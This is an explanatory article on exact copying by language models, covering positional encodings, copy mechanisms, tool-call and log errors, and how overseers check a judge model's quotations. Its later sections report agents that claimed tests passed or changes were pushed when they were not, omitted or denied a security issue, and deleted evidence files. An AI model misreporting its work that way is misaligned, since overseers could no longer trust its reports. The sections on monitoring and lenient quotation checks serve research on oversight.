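Smaller models gained less. A 2D-RoPE model with 730 million parameters and the same ratio of training data to model size scored 74.6% at 2,000 symbols and 12.8% at 4,000. The results also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how much each fine-tuning step changes the weights. The largest 2D-RoPE model's accuracy at 8,000 symbols was 14.6% with the lowest rate tested and 99.0% with the highest.

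2D-RoPE had little effect on general ability in these experiments. The largest model averaged 46.8% on a set of common-sense tests, compared with 45.9% for RoPE, while the smallest scored one point lower than its RoPE counterpart. But pretraining used contexts of only about 2,000 tokens, so it's unclear how 2D-RoPE would affect performance on long documents. The researchers also used it from the start of pretraining and didn't test adding it to an existing model.

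### When the line breaks are in the wrong places

The binary strings were each on a single line, which suits the method. If the source has 40 lines, each line of the copy is about 40 rows below its original, and if it has 60, about 60 rows. The model again has to work out a distance that depends on the source's length, this time in rows. A quotation that starts in the middle of a line causes a similar problem with columns.

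If the text has no line breaks at all, everything is in one row and 2D-RoPE works much like ordinary RoPE. Replacing the line break with an asterisk removed most of its advantage on longer strings. Wen and colleagues therefore designed a variant, Auto-2D-RoPE, that learns where rows should begin. In each layer, the model computes two numbers, *u* and *v*, from its representation of the current token and uses them to place the next one:

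new column = *u* × (old column) + *v*

new row = old row + (1 − *u*)

If *u* and *v* are both close to 1, the next token goes one column to the right in the same row. If both are close to 0, it goes to the start of a new row. This lets the model learn to treat an asterisk, or any other separator, as a line break. When an asterisk replaced the line break, Auto-2D-RoPE still copied longer strings than it had trained on. Wen and colleagues leave open how to scale it up to practical language models.

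### Position markers and repeated layers

Another approach is to put the positions into the text itself. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) gives each input token its own marker, called a signpost.

Adding a unique marker before each item makes repeated text unambiguous. For example, a list of four 7s might become a 7 b 7 c 7 d 7. Every pair of neighbouring tokens then includes a marker that occurs only once in the source, so a model that matches two tokens always finds a single place to continue. This makes context-based copying work for any content, and a program can remove the markers afterwards. Numbering the lines of a document has a similar effect, although text within a line can still repeat.

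Kraus and colleagues use markers to get around the difficulty of copying arbitrary strings in step-by-step reasoning. They prove that if the number of available markers grows with the problem, an idealized form of training can produce transformers that carry out any computation correctly at lengths beyond those in training. With a fixed vocabulary, the same theory guarantees this only for a much more limited class of problems.

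In experiments by Kraus and colleagues, markers helped small models handle longer inputs on two reasoning tasks. When tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements, models with markers handled inputs about 1.7 times as long as those in training. Adding numbers as markers to prompts also generally improved the results of three pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The experiments didn't test plain copying, so only the theory supports the expected benefit there.

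Giving every token a marker roughly doubles the length of the text. The model must also be trained on high-numbered markers that short training texts would never reach. Kraus and colleagues include these by starting the numbering at a random point in each training example.

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it writes each token. In principle, the extra passes let it do longer calculations with positions, such as moving along the source one place per pass, without more weights. But each pass takes time, and the model still has to learn to use the extra passes correctly.

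### What fine-tuning fixes

Fine-tuning helps most when a model can already copy the text but hasn't learned exactly what the user wants, as with the contract clauses. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on that task from 16.3% to 96.5%, which took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor at the speed that Zhang and colleagues report.

The same model still failed to copy many binary strings after Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 200,000 of them. Context-based copying is usually enough for contract clauses, which seldom repeat long passages, but repetitive binary strings require a better way to track position, and fine-tuning didn't reliably produce one. Some test strings were up to four times as long as the ones used for fine-tuning, so the model may have failed partly because it didn't generalize to longer strings.

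Training a model harder on copying can damage its other abilities. When Wen and colleagues doubled the learning rate for their largest RoPE model, its accuracy at 2,000 symbols rose only from 26.8% to 31.0%, while its average on the common-sense tests fell from 45.9% to 36.8%. The same change lowered the 2D-RoPE model's average on those tests by less than one point. A suitable architecture therefore seems to make copying easier to learn without damaging other skills.

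### Pointer networks and their successors

Researchers built copying into language models before transformers became standard. CopyNet, from 2016, and pointer-generator networks, from 2017, could take a word directly from the source instead of choosing it from a vocabulary. A pointer-generator network combines the two options:

probability of a word = *g* × (its vocabulary probability) + (1 − *g*) × (attention on it in the source)

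The network computes *g* at each step. If *g* is 0.2 and 95% of the attention is on a misspelled word such as "prios", that word has a probability of at least 76%, even if it isn't in the vocabulary. But the network still has to point to the right place and stop at the right time. Zhang and colleagues note that these designs were meant to improve output in general, not to copy every character exactly.

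### Correcting the copy as the model writes

CopyGen, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, adds a similar copying mechanism to an existing model without changing its weights. It uses three small networks, called heads, which have no connection to attention heads. They control when to copy, how far to copy and when to stop:

1. CopyGen finds the longest run of recent output tokens that also occurs in the source. If the run has at least five tokens, the first head decides whether to start copying. Otherwise, the model writes its next token in the usual way.
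2. The second head predicts how many tokens to copy, and CopyGen proposes that many from the source.
3. The model computes scores for the proposed tokens, and the third head adjusts them. CopyGen accepts the proposal up to the first token that fails the check.

The check uses the source margin, which is the score of the next source token minus the highest score of any other token. Correctly copied tokens usually have large positive margins. The margin is typically just below zero at wrong tokens inside a passage, and just above zero at overruns, where copying continues after it should have ended.

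The third head can add or subtract up to 8 points. Adding 1 point keeps the copy going if the source token trails by 0.2 in the middle of a passage, and subtracting 1 point stops it if the source token leads by 0.3 at the end. A fixed correction can't fix both kinds of error because their margins overlap. Adding 1 point everywhere raised Qwen3-8B's average on the three practical tasks only from 58.0% to 59.5%, while the learned correction raised it to 72.9%. The head does better because it also uses the model's internal state.

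Across three open models and four tasks, CopyGen raised average exact match from 51.9% to 70.3%. Zhang and colleagues compared it with several other methods that use the source during writing:

- LLMA and CopySpec propose text from the source but accept only what the model would have written anyway, so they save time without changing accuracy.
- A method based on PICARD, a system for generating valid database queries, allows only tokens that continue a passage in the source.
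- Longest-Copy finds the longest match and copies what follows by a fixed rule.
- CopySpan is a pointer-generator network that copies whole spans.

| Method | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random keys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 13.7% | 62.3% | 76.9% | 54.5% | 51.9% |
| LLMA, CopySpec | 13.7% | 62.3% | 76.9% | 54.5% | 51.9% |
| PICARD-style | 0% | 62.5% | 89.4% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
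| Longest-Copy | 0% | 12.4% | 92.9% | 0% | 26.3% |
| CopySpan | 3.3% | 19.5% | 85.0% | 20.4% | 32.1% |
| CopyGen | 23.6% | 86.4% | 82.7% | 88.4% | 70.3% |

CopyGen did best on every task except code, where CopySpan and two of the simple rules beat it. Its average on code is low mainly because Qwen3-4B scored 55.0%, while the other two models both scored 96.5%.

CopyGen also helped on random keys, where fine-tuning had not. Adding it to the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B raised the score from 56.0% to 90.4%. Across all models and tasks, adding it after fine-tuning raised average exact match from 91.3% to 95.2%.

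It also saves time, because the model can check many proposed tokens in one step instead of writing them one by one. On average, CopyGen produced about 15 times as many tokens per second as the unmodified models. With vLLM, a program for running models efficiently, the average speedup for Qwen3-8B was 5.7 times, but only 1.2 times on code.

### Where CopyGen falls short

Some of the gain may come from learning where the benchmark's reference answers end, because Zhang and colleagues trained the heads on examples of the same tasks. When they trained CopyGen on two of the practical tasks and tested it on the third, Qwen3-8B scored 85.5% on articles, almost as high as with training on articles. When they held out contracts instead, the gain disappeared.

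CopyGen starts only after five matching tokens, so the model has to write a short file name, or the opening of a longer quotation, on its own. CopyGen finds its place in the source by matching recent tokens, so repetitive text is still ambiguous. If several places match, it uses the one from which it can copy the most, which could make it more likely to copy too much. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it on long runs or repeating patterns.

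CopyGen needs the model's scores and internal states at each step, so the company that runs a model could add it, but a customer who receives only finished text could not.

### Leaving the copying to software

Longest-Copy scored zero on contracts and random keys even though it copies characters correctly, straight from the source. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to failing to identify where the requested passage starts and stops. A language model can choose those boundaries, and ordinary software can then copy the text between them.

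A model copies by reference when it identifies a text instead of retyping it. It might write an instruction to insert lines 40 to 58 of a contract, and a program then fetches those lines from the stored file. The model could also write a script that loads the 300 calibration readings from a file. If the readings exist only in a chat message, the program that passes messages to the model can save that message under a name for the model to use.

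If the program works correctly and the stored file hasn't changed, the inserted text matches the original in every character. As with a file-copy command, this is true whatever the text says and however long it is.

A reference is also much shorter than the text it stands for. The 300 readings take up about 2,800 tokens if the tokenizer groups digits in threes. With 99.99% accuracy per token and independent errors, a model would copy all 300 readings correctly about 76% of the time, but would write a ten-token reference correctly about 99.9% of the time.

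An error in the reference can still be serious, because the program then copies the wrong text perfectly. If the model writes "lines 40 to 57" instead of "lines 40 to 58", the program inserts an incomplete clause without any warning. Line numbers carry this risk because almost any wrong number is still a valid line number. A long random identifier is harder for the model to copy, but a mistake in it will almost certainly match nothing, so the program can report an error.

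The model can also mark a passage by quoting its first and last few words. The program can reject the reference if either quotation is missing from the source or occurs more than once. But the program can't check whether the model chose the right clause, or whether the user also wanted the next paragraph.

### Checking a copy afterwards

When the model has to write out the text itself, a program can compare the result with the source. If the program knows exactly which passage the model should have copied, it can detect every difference, including a single changed digit.

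Often the program has only the whole document and can check whether the model's text occurs somewhere in it. This check catches altered characters but misses many overruns and truncations, because the copied text still occurs in the document. If the same sentence appears in two contracts, the check also can't show which one the model was quoting.

After a failed check, the program can ask the model to try again. If each attempt has a 76% chance of success and failures are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed more than 98% of the time. But some failures aren't independent. A model that always picks the highest-scoring token will usually repeat its mistake when given the same prompt, and a model that can't write a particular token may fail every time. In those cases, the program needs to insert the text itself.

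## What do tool calls and logs lose when the model retypes text?

A language model working as an agent acts by writing tool calls, structured messages that name a program and give its input values. The software around the model, called the harness, runs each call and adds the result to the context. Many of the input values, such as file paths and account numbers, are text that the model has just read and has to retype.

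Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and a lookup tool returns the order number R-40077719.

| Step | Software or model | What happens to the number |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The lookup tool returns it | Software | Every character survives |
| 2. The harness adds it to the context | Software | Every character survives, unless the harness shortens or masks the result |
| 3. The model writes it into a refund call | Model | Any copying error is possible |
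| 4. The harness logs the call | Software | The log keeps what the model wrote, including mistakes |
| 5. The harness passes the call to the refund program | Software | Plain digits survive, but some software changes quotation marks, backslashes or long text |
| 6. The program makes the refund | Software | It uses whatever number it received |
| 7. The model tells the customer which order it refunded | Model | Any copying error is possible again |

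The model copies the number twice, and the two copies can differ. If it drops a 7 only in step 3, the program looks up order R-4007719. If that order exists, the refund goes to the wrong customer, while the reply in step 7 has the right number.

A wrong value in step 3 can also come from step 2. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), the Hermes Agent harness masks strings that look like secret keys, keeping only the first six and last four characters. A model that has seen only those characters cannot copy the rest of the key. Claude Code and OpenCode mask nothing, but every harness in the study shortens long tool output.

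### Miscopied values and invented ones

A miscopied value differs from an invented one in having a source in the context. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts a value as invented if the context never supplied it, even if the model guesses it correctly. Most measurements of wrong values don't separate miscopied values from invented ones.

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent and found 9,595 tool calls, about 8% of the total, that relied on something that didn't exist. About 43% of these involved files or folders. In one, the agent tried to import `textual.src` when the folder was `src/textual`. The agent could have misread a folder listing or guessed from habit, and the count doesn't separate these causes. It also leaves out any miscopied path that happened to match a real file.

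When agents recovered from these errors, they needed a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens. The errors are fairly easy to catch. When a program checked names and paths before each call ran, 94% of its warnings were correct, and agents then corrected about 95% of the faulty calls.

Wrong identifiers also appear when a model only has to select from a table. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models had to return gene identifiers from a table of gene measurements. ChatGPT and Gemini returned only identifiers that were in the table, but Claude returned 20 per run that were not. The count doesn't distinguish near-copies of real entries from invented identifiers.

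Some wrong values in tool calls are exact copies of the wrong item, so better copying would not prevent them. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) reports tests in which agents always chose the right tool, but with several methods they still acted on the wrong person or record in about a quarter of runs.

Some values can't be copied because the request doesn't give them in full. In a sample item from *Intent2Tx* (2026), a benchmark of Ethereum transactions, the request includes the recipient's full address but gives the minimum amount only as "153.71M". The reference answer for that amount has 28 digits. A wrong final digit in the amount therefore can't be a copying error, though a wrong address could be.

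Developers can reduce how much the model has to retype. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that replacing long random identifiers with readable names, or even simple index numbers, made Claude more precise in retrieval tasks, though it gives no figures. Developers can also restrict what the model can write. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) allowed only addresses and arguments that a service's specification permits, which eliminated illegal ones. But the model can still write a valid order number other than the one the customer meant.

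Models also sometimes write a new identifier where they need to repeat an old one. Some services use an operation identifier to recognise repeated requests, so that they don't charge a customer twice. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in 17 cases where an agent's code had failed halfway and the agent had to continue. The model tended to give the same operation a new identifier, so the service could not recognise the repeat. This small pilot suggests that software rather than the model should supply these identifiers.

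### Editing tools that require an exact quotation

File-editing tools test copying because they often compare the model's quotation with the file. Anthropic's documentation for its text editor tool says that the text being replaced "must match exactly, including whitespace and indentation", and advises developers to make sure it matches in only one place. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found that edits whose quoted text matched nothing in the file were especially common in runs that failed to solve the task.

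A match can fail for reasons other than a miscopied character. In *Hashline vs Replace*, the developer nwyin looked at 134 edits by three models, 20 of which failed. About 11 of the failed edits contained invented text, about eight included line numbers in the quotation, and only one had a stray space at the end of a line.

Including line numbers when quoting a file is an understandable mistake, because viewing tools often print a number before each line, as Anthropic's does in its worked example. The model has to leave these numbers out. A model that includes them has copied the displayed text but failed to separate the numbers from the file's contents.

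The sample is small, and other developers have evidently seen more cases where the retyped text almost matches the file. The editing tool in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* tries nine kinds of match in turn, some of which ignore indentation or extra spaces. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* describes a model writing curly quotation marks where the file has straight ones, and the tool treats the two as equivalent. In nwyin's test, a similar but simpler fallback never found a match that exact comparison had missed.

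Lenient matching saves some edits that would otherwise fail, but it can put others in the wrong place. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) found that exact matching never silently misplaced an edit when the tool rejected quotations that matched more than one passage. When the tool instead accepted the first match, 2% of edits silently went to the wrong place. Repeated text is a problem here, as it is in context-based copying.

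A tool can instead let the model refer to the old text without retyping it. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, the security researcher @_can1357 (2026) put a tag of two or three characters on every line and had models cite the tags. This matched or beat exact quotation for most of the 16 models tested. But nwyin found no clear winner in a similar comparison. With tags, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95% to 70% on Python tasks and rose from 80% to 85% on TypeScript, a difference of one task.

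### Changes after the model has written the call

A command, unlike a copied file, passes through several programs that interpret it. Some of them treat quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks as instructions, so the software's handling of text, like the model's, depends on what the text contains.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, tested whether meaning changed in 47,828 commands that coding agents ran on Windows at one company. They replaced the program that would have run each command with one that only reported what it received, then checked for changes in meaning using the receiving program's own parser.

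About 12,000 of the commands contained text at risk, such as pairs of backslashes, nested quotation marks or at least 1,000 characters. Of these, 10.0% changed on the way, which is about 2.5% of all the commands. For Claude Code's Bash tool, 12.0% of the commands at risk changed. One fault merged each pair of backslashes into a single backslash, and 80.7% of the commands with this fault ran the wrong action without any reported error. Another fault cut off very long commands.

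Whether commands change depends heavily on the system. On Linux, none of the 4,012 commands from nine developers changed, nor did any of another 161,214 from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because the harness passed each command directly to the shell. Some harnesses that typed or rewrote commands before passing them on did change them on Linux too.

Long arguments can also go wrong when no shell is involved. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) describes a server that wrapped a model's long arguments in an extra layer of JSON. The file-writing tool then found no path, although the model had supplied one.

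Such failures look like the model's mistakes. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 306 of the 426 commands that failed with a parse error had been correct when the model wrote them, but the error messages referred to the model's text. In a sample of 102 failures, one AI judge that read the transcripts attributed 97 to the model, while human annotators traced 56 to the software.

The repair, INTACT, sends the command by a route that the faulty program doesn't interpret, such as a file, or refuses to run it. It recovered 137 of 173 benchmark failures (79.2%) in which a command had changed. It recovered none of the 187 failures without a changed command, which is good evidence that it fixed the right problem. Showing the model both the original and the changed command did not significantly help.

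### What an investigator can recover from a log

If the harness saved both the tool result and the refund call, an investigator can compare R-40077719 with R-4007719 and find the missing digit. The log shows the error exactly as the model made it because software recorded the call directly, without having the model retype it.

An investigator can see what the model wrote only if the harness logs the call before any software corrects or changes it. To learn what ran, the investigator also needs a record from the receiving program. To learn what the model could have copied, they need the tool result as the model saw it, after any masking or shortening.

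Even an exact log doesn't show whether an action was right. Trofimov and Novikov checked the calls that agents made after a failure against the database and the user's task. A rule that flagged repeated calls found only 41% of the harmful recoveries. Many of the others were first-time errors, such as ordering the wrong product, which look like normal calls in a log.

### What a model's own report adds and leaves out

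When a model reports on its work, it often retypes text inexactly. In the worked example in Anthropic's documentation, Claude's edit call quotes a line of code with its four leading spaces, but its closing explanation quotes the line without them. This is harmless in an explanation, but anyone who needs the exact text of the edit has to take it from the call.

Agents can also report actions they never took. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' statements with their session logs. One agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only read and searched files. Another said it had pushed its changes to a remote server, but the log contained no push command.

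An agent's report can mention a problem and still get the details wrong. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes tests in which a planted file had the same name as a software module, so an agent could run the file's code by accident. The code ran in 62 trials, but only 13 final reports mentioned the security issue, and some of those denied that the code had run. Agents had sometimes deleted or overwritten the file that would have shown that it ran. The researchers worked out what had happened by comparing the agents' commands with an independent history of file changes.

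An investigator can use the model's report to see what it told the user and which actions to look for in the log, but the report isn't proof that those actions happened or of which characters the model sent.

### When a summary replaces the original

Agents on long tasks eventually fill their context. The harness then has a model summarise the earlier messages and replaces them with the summary, which is called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives anything the summary leaves out.

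If the summary drops a digit and records the number as R-4007719, every later call can copy that number perfectly and still be wrong. Comparing those calls with the model's current context would show no error. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that the summary alone isn't enough to detect such mistakes. To find where the digit disappeared, an investigator needs the original messages, if the harness kept them. The summary is still evidence of what the model had to work with afterwards.

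Omissions may be more common than copying errors. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a summary reduced 2,000 pharmacology facts from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. Claude then answered eight of 20 questions about the facts correctly and, for the other 12, reported that the information was gone. It gave no wrong answers, but even if it were wrong 10% of the time, a sample of 20 would contain no wrong answers about 12% of the time. The summary was also too short to spell out 40% of the facts, the share Claude answered correctly, so some correct answers may have come from its training.

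What the agent loses depends on where else the information exists. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but can't recover a rule that appeared only in a message. Similarly, an agent can look up an order number in a database again, but may not be able to recover one that a customer typed into the chat.

### Slip, invention or deception?

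Suppose the log shows a refund for R-4007719, but the model told the customer that it had refunded R-40077719. The model may have miscopied the number in the call, or it may have noticed the error and hidden it. The two texts alone don't show which happened, so *MCAIR* (2026) treats a false report of completion as a mismatch with the record, not as evidence of intentional deception.

The best place to look for the cause of a wrong number in a tool call is the context the model had when it wrote the call. If the correct number was there and the wrong one differs by a single digit, especially in a run of repeated digits, the model probably miscopied it. If nothing similar was there, the model probably invented the number, perhaps because masking or a summary had removed the original. If the wrong number belongs to another order in the context, the model may have chosen the wrong record.

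Rerunning the same step can help show whether an error came from copying. If the error disappears when a short name replaces the number, copying was probably the problem. But an error that recurs every time isn't necessarily deliberate, since slips can recur too.

Evidence of deception has to show that the model had the correct information and wrote something else. In the module tests, agents expressed awareness of a risk in 46 of the 62 trials but reported the issue in only 13. They may have concealed it, or they may have left it out of the final report because they treated it as minor. A denial that the code ran is more suspicious if the model had already read output showing that it did. For the tests that never ran, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* suggests that the agent may well have believed its claim.

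Across many runs, random copying errors should make the work look worse about as often as better, so reports that nearly always err in the model's favour need another explanation. Training may have rewarded confident reports of success, which could produce this bias without any intention to deceive. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studied false claims by agents that had no instruction or pressure to lie. Repeating such runs with the same actions and an added penalty for admitting failure would show whether the penalty changes what the model reports.

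## What can an overseer conclude from a model's quotation?

An agent's log can be too long for a person to read in full, so developers often have a second model read it and report anything worrying. If that model quotes the passages its verdict is based on, a person can read just the quotes, and a program can check that they appear in the log.

Anthropic launched Petri, a set of open-source tools for testing models, in October 2025. An auditor model puts the model under test through simulated situations, and a judge model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to HackerNoon, the judge first extracts and cites passages from a transcript, then bases its analysis on them, which makes it less likely to invent details.

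In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a short story, and a judge who could not read the story had to choose between them. The debaters put their quotations in tags. A program converted each quotation and the story to lower case, removed the punctuation, and searched for the quotation in the story. It then labelled the quotation verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified ones.

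GPT-4-Turbo judges chose the right answer less often when the debaters could argue but not quote, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judges did best when the debaters could only quote. But model judges sometimes accepted quotations that the program had labelled unverified, so it may be safer to hide these quotations from a model judge than to tell it to ignore them.

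### Which differences should a check ignore?

The strictest check accepts a quotation only if every character matches. It rejects a quotation that has straight quotation marks where the source has curly ones, so many checkers first normalise both texts, which means removing differences that shouldn't count.

Whether a difference is harmless depends on the text. Ignoring case and punctuation works well for short stories, but in an agent's log it could hide what the agent did. The command `rm -rf ./build` deletes a folder inside the current one, while `rm -rf /build` deletes a folder at the top level of the disk. Without punctuation, both become "rm rf build", and "1.5 mg" becomes "15 mg". Any check that ignores case would also miss the error in the private key from the tests by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, where the model wrote a lowercase p for a capital P.

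Ellipses cause a similar problem. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and to follow each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Their checker accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if the fragments around it occur in the cited section in the right order, ignoring fragments of fewer than ten characters. Under this rule, a model could quote "The drug is not recommended for children" as "The drug is … recommended for children" and pass. For 11 of the 14 models, fewer than 1% of quotations relied on this rule, so removing it would have made little difference to their pass rates.

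### Matching by similarity

Some checkers calculate how similar a quotation is to the source and accept it if the similarity is above a threshold. This allows for small slips, but a small slip can reverse the meaning. For example, if the source says "the method does not improve accuracy on the larger test set" and the model leaves out "not", the quotation still has ten of the eleven words and could be accepted.

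Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, describe a system that checks whether a research paper's ideas are new. If the system's model concludes that an earlier paper undermines a claim of novelty, it has to quote both papers. A program ignores case and the punctuation around words, matches pieces of each quotation, called anchors, against the source, and calculates a confidence score:

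confidence = 0.7 × (average coverage of the matched anchors) + 0.3 × (share of anchors matched)

An anchor counts as matched if at least 60% of it agrees with the source. The program halves the score if the matched anchors are more than 300 tokens apart, and it accepts a quotation if the final score is above 0.6.

We can treat the sentence without "not" as a single anchor. Its longest unbroken match with the source is "improve accuracy on the larger test set", seven of its ten words. Even if only that stretch counts, the confidence is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.79, and the quotation passes.

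The formula is also lenient towards partly invented quotations, because it averages coverage only over the anchors that matched. If one anchor in ten matches perfectly and the other nine match nothing, the confidence is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, which still passes. The distance rule is much stricter. It halves the score, to at most 0.5, so a quotation assembled from distant passages always fails.

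Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, use a similarity score for a different purpose. They planted errors in research papers, asked models to return the passages that contained them, and needed to know whether a model had found the right place. Their score counts the words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of word edits) / (number of words in the longer text)

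A score above 0.5 counts as a match. Xi and colleagues chose this measure over several others. Comparing meanings could match a different passage that makes a similar point, and comparing characters penalises trivial differences in formatting. Comparing sets of words ignores order, so it can't distinguish "algorithm A is better than B" from "algorithm B is better than A".

Their own score distinguishes these two sentences, but not by enough to reject the match. Each has six words, and two replacements turn one into the other, so the similarity is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. The sentence missing its "not" scores 1 − 1/11 = 0.91. Accepting such matches is reasonable for finding a passage, since both versions point to the same place, but it would be a poor way to verify what the passage says.

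An overseer can get the benefits of both kinds of rule by using a loose match to find the passage and then reading the source's own words, which include the missing "not". The program should also highlight where the model's quotation differs from the source, because the model may have based its verdict on the misquotation.

The right response to a failed quotation check depends on whether a false alarm or a missed problem is worse. OpenNovelty automatically withdraws a finding against a paper if it can't verify the quotations, because its designers consider a false accusation more harmful than a missed overlap. An overseer looking for dangerous behaviour would usually be more concerned about missing a problem. Withdrawing a warning because of one miscopied character could hide a real one, so a person should look at the passage first.

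### What a failed check means

If slips are much more common than inventions, a quotation that fails an exact check is more likely to be a slip. Suppose, for illustration, that a model produces 1,000 quotations, invents 10 of them, and makes a small slip in 5% of the other 990. About 60 quotations would fail the check, 10 of them invented and about 50 with slips. An overseer who treated every failure as an invention would be wrong about five times out of six.

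More accurate copying would make each failure more informative. If the slip rate fell to 0.5%, about 15 quotations would fail, and two thirds of them would be inventions. A looser check that accepted all the slips would reject only the 10 inventions, but it would miss any slips that changed the meaning.

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) report real figures in *VetScore*. They gave six models 67 questions about veterinary medicine, with up to ten research articles per question, and told the models to support every claim with excerpts. The models produced about 12,650 excerpts. A program searched for each excerpt in the cited article, and a language model then sorted those it didn't find into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications. The last column below is calculated from the others.

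| Model | Exact match in the article | Also allowing ellipses and formatting differences | Also allowing faithful paraphrases | Fabricated share of exact-match failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.6% | 96.6% | 99.7% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 87.3% | 93.8% | 98.3% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.7% | 96.5% | 99.3% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.0% | 91.0% | 98.1% | 8% |
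| Mistral Small 4 | 49.7% | 62.1% | 85.5% | 29% |

For five of the six models, failures were even less likely to be fabrications than in the illustration, but nearly three in ten of Mistral Small's failures were fabrications. A failed check is therefore much stronger evidence of fabrication with some models than with others. The smallest shares are rough estimates, because the model that sorted the failures classified only 89% of a hand-checked sample correctly.

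Many of the failures were excerpts shortened with ellipses rather than copying errors. GPT-5.4 often did this, and allowing for it raised its score from 80.7% to 93.6%. A paraphrase inside quotation marks, however, misleads an overseer, who will take the wording as the source's own.

### How accurate the best models are

Newer models did better in the clinical test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced all 682 of its quotations character for character. Claude Opus 5 did so for 99.5% of its 1,065, and the rest passed after normalisation. But a model that misquoted 0.3% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of producing 1,065 quotations without a failure, so this result can't rule out an error rate of a few in a thousand.

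Smaller and older models were much less reliable. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations, 44.8% matched exactly and 69.0% matched under the looser rules. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 55.8% and 66.2%. These results suggest testing small models' quotations before using them to review large numbers of transcripts, which developers may want to do because small models are cheap.

GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% on exact matches in the clinical study, well above its score in the veterinary one. The two studies used different documents and instructions, so a model's accuracy in one setting is only a rough guide to its accuracy in another. The quotations were short, averaging 128 characters in the veterinary study and 176 for Claude Opus 5 in the clinical one, so the results don't show how well the models would quote a whole page.

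A result from *FLAWS*, by Xi and colleagues, suggests that technical text is harder to quote. To plant an error in a paper, a model had to quote the original passage from the paper's LaTeX source, the code that typesetting software turns into a finished page. A program discarded the change if no passage in the source was at least about 90% similar to the quotation. This step removed 12% of the remaining changes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21% of those by GPT-5. One change could involve several quotations, so the failure rate per quotation may have been lower.

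### When the evidence is hard to copy

Models make more copying errors on repetitive text, such as many logs, than on ordinary prose. These errors are therefore harder to manage than random ones, whose frequency an overseer could estimate from a small sample.

The same average error rate of 5% can then hide a large gap in the evidence. In the illustration, suppose that 100 of the 990 genuine quotations come from repetitive logs and the rest from ordinary prose. If the model makes a slip in 41% of the log quotations and 1% of the others, the total is still about 50 failed quotations. An overseer who discarded them all would lose almost none of the evidence from prose but two fifths of the evidence from logs.

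Sometimes the detail that makes a passage hard to copy is also the reason the passage matters. Suppose an agent sent a password to "paypa1.com", with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. Models sometimes correct unusual spellings when they copy text, so a model judging the agent might quote the address as "paypal.com". A check that requires an exact match would reject this quotation, while a check that allows small differences would accept it even though it no longer shows that the address was fake.

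Neither medical study tested logs or code, but overseers can measure quotation errors on their own material. A program can select passages from old logs, prompt the model to quote them, and report the error rate separately for prose, code and logs. A model with a high error rate on logs could still review them if the software, not the model, supplied the quoted text.

### Pointing instead of quoting

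A model can also support its verdict by pointing to a passage, which software then displays from the stored file. *Verifiable by Construction* describes an earlier system, LongCite, whose developers trained models to cite sentences by index.

The reference can still be wrong. Xi and colleagues considered having models give a passage's start and end positions as numbers, but they used quotations because earlier research had found models unreliable at giving positions.

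Asking for both a pointer and a quotation exposes such mistakes. Kartáč and colleagues had models give line numbers with their excerpts. DeepSeek V3.2's excerpts matched the cited article 77.0% of the time but the cited lines only 71.4% of the time. In the other 5.6% of cases, the words were right but the line numbers were wrong.

There is weak evidence that tools with built-in citations invent less. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) compared three tools on questions about supplied documents. Unsupported statements, including several fabricated quotations, appeared in 10 of 25 answers from ChatGPT and Gemini but in 2 of 15 from Google's NotebookLM, which attaches citations. If all three tools were equally reliable, NotebookLM would still do this well by chance about 7% of the time. The tools also differ in other ways, so the citations may not be the cause.

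### What a verified quotation leaves open

An exact match proves that the quoted words are in the source, but not who said them or in what sense. The words "delete the backups" in a transcript could be the agent's plan, a user's request, or part of a web page the agent was reading. They could also follow "I must not". A check is more useful if it searches only the message the judge cites and shows the sentences around the match.

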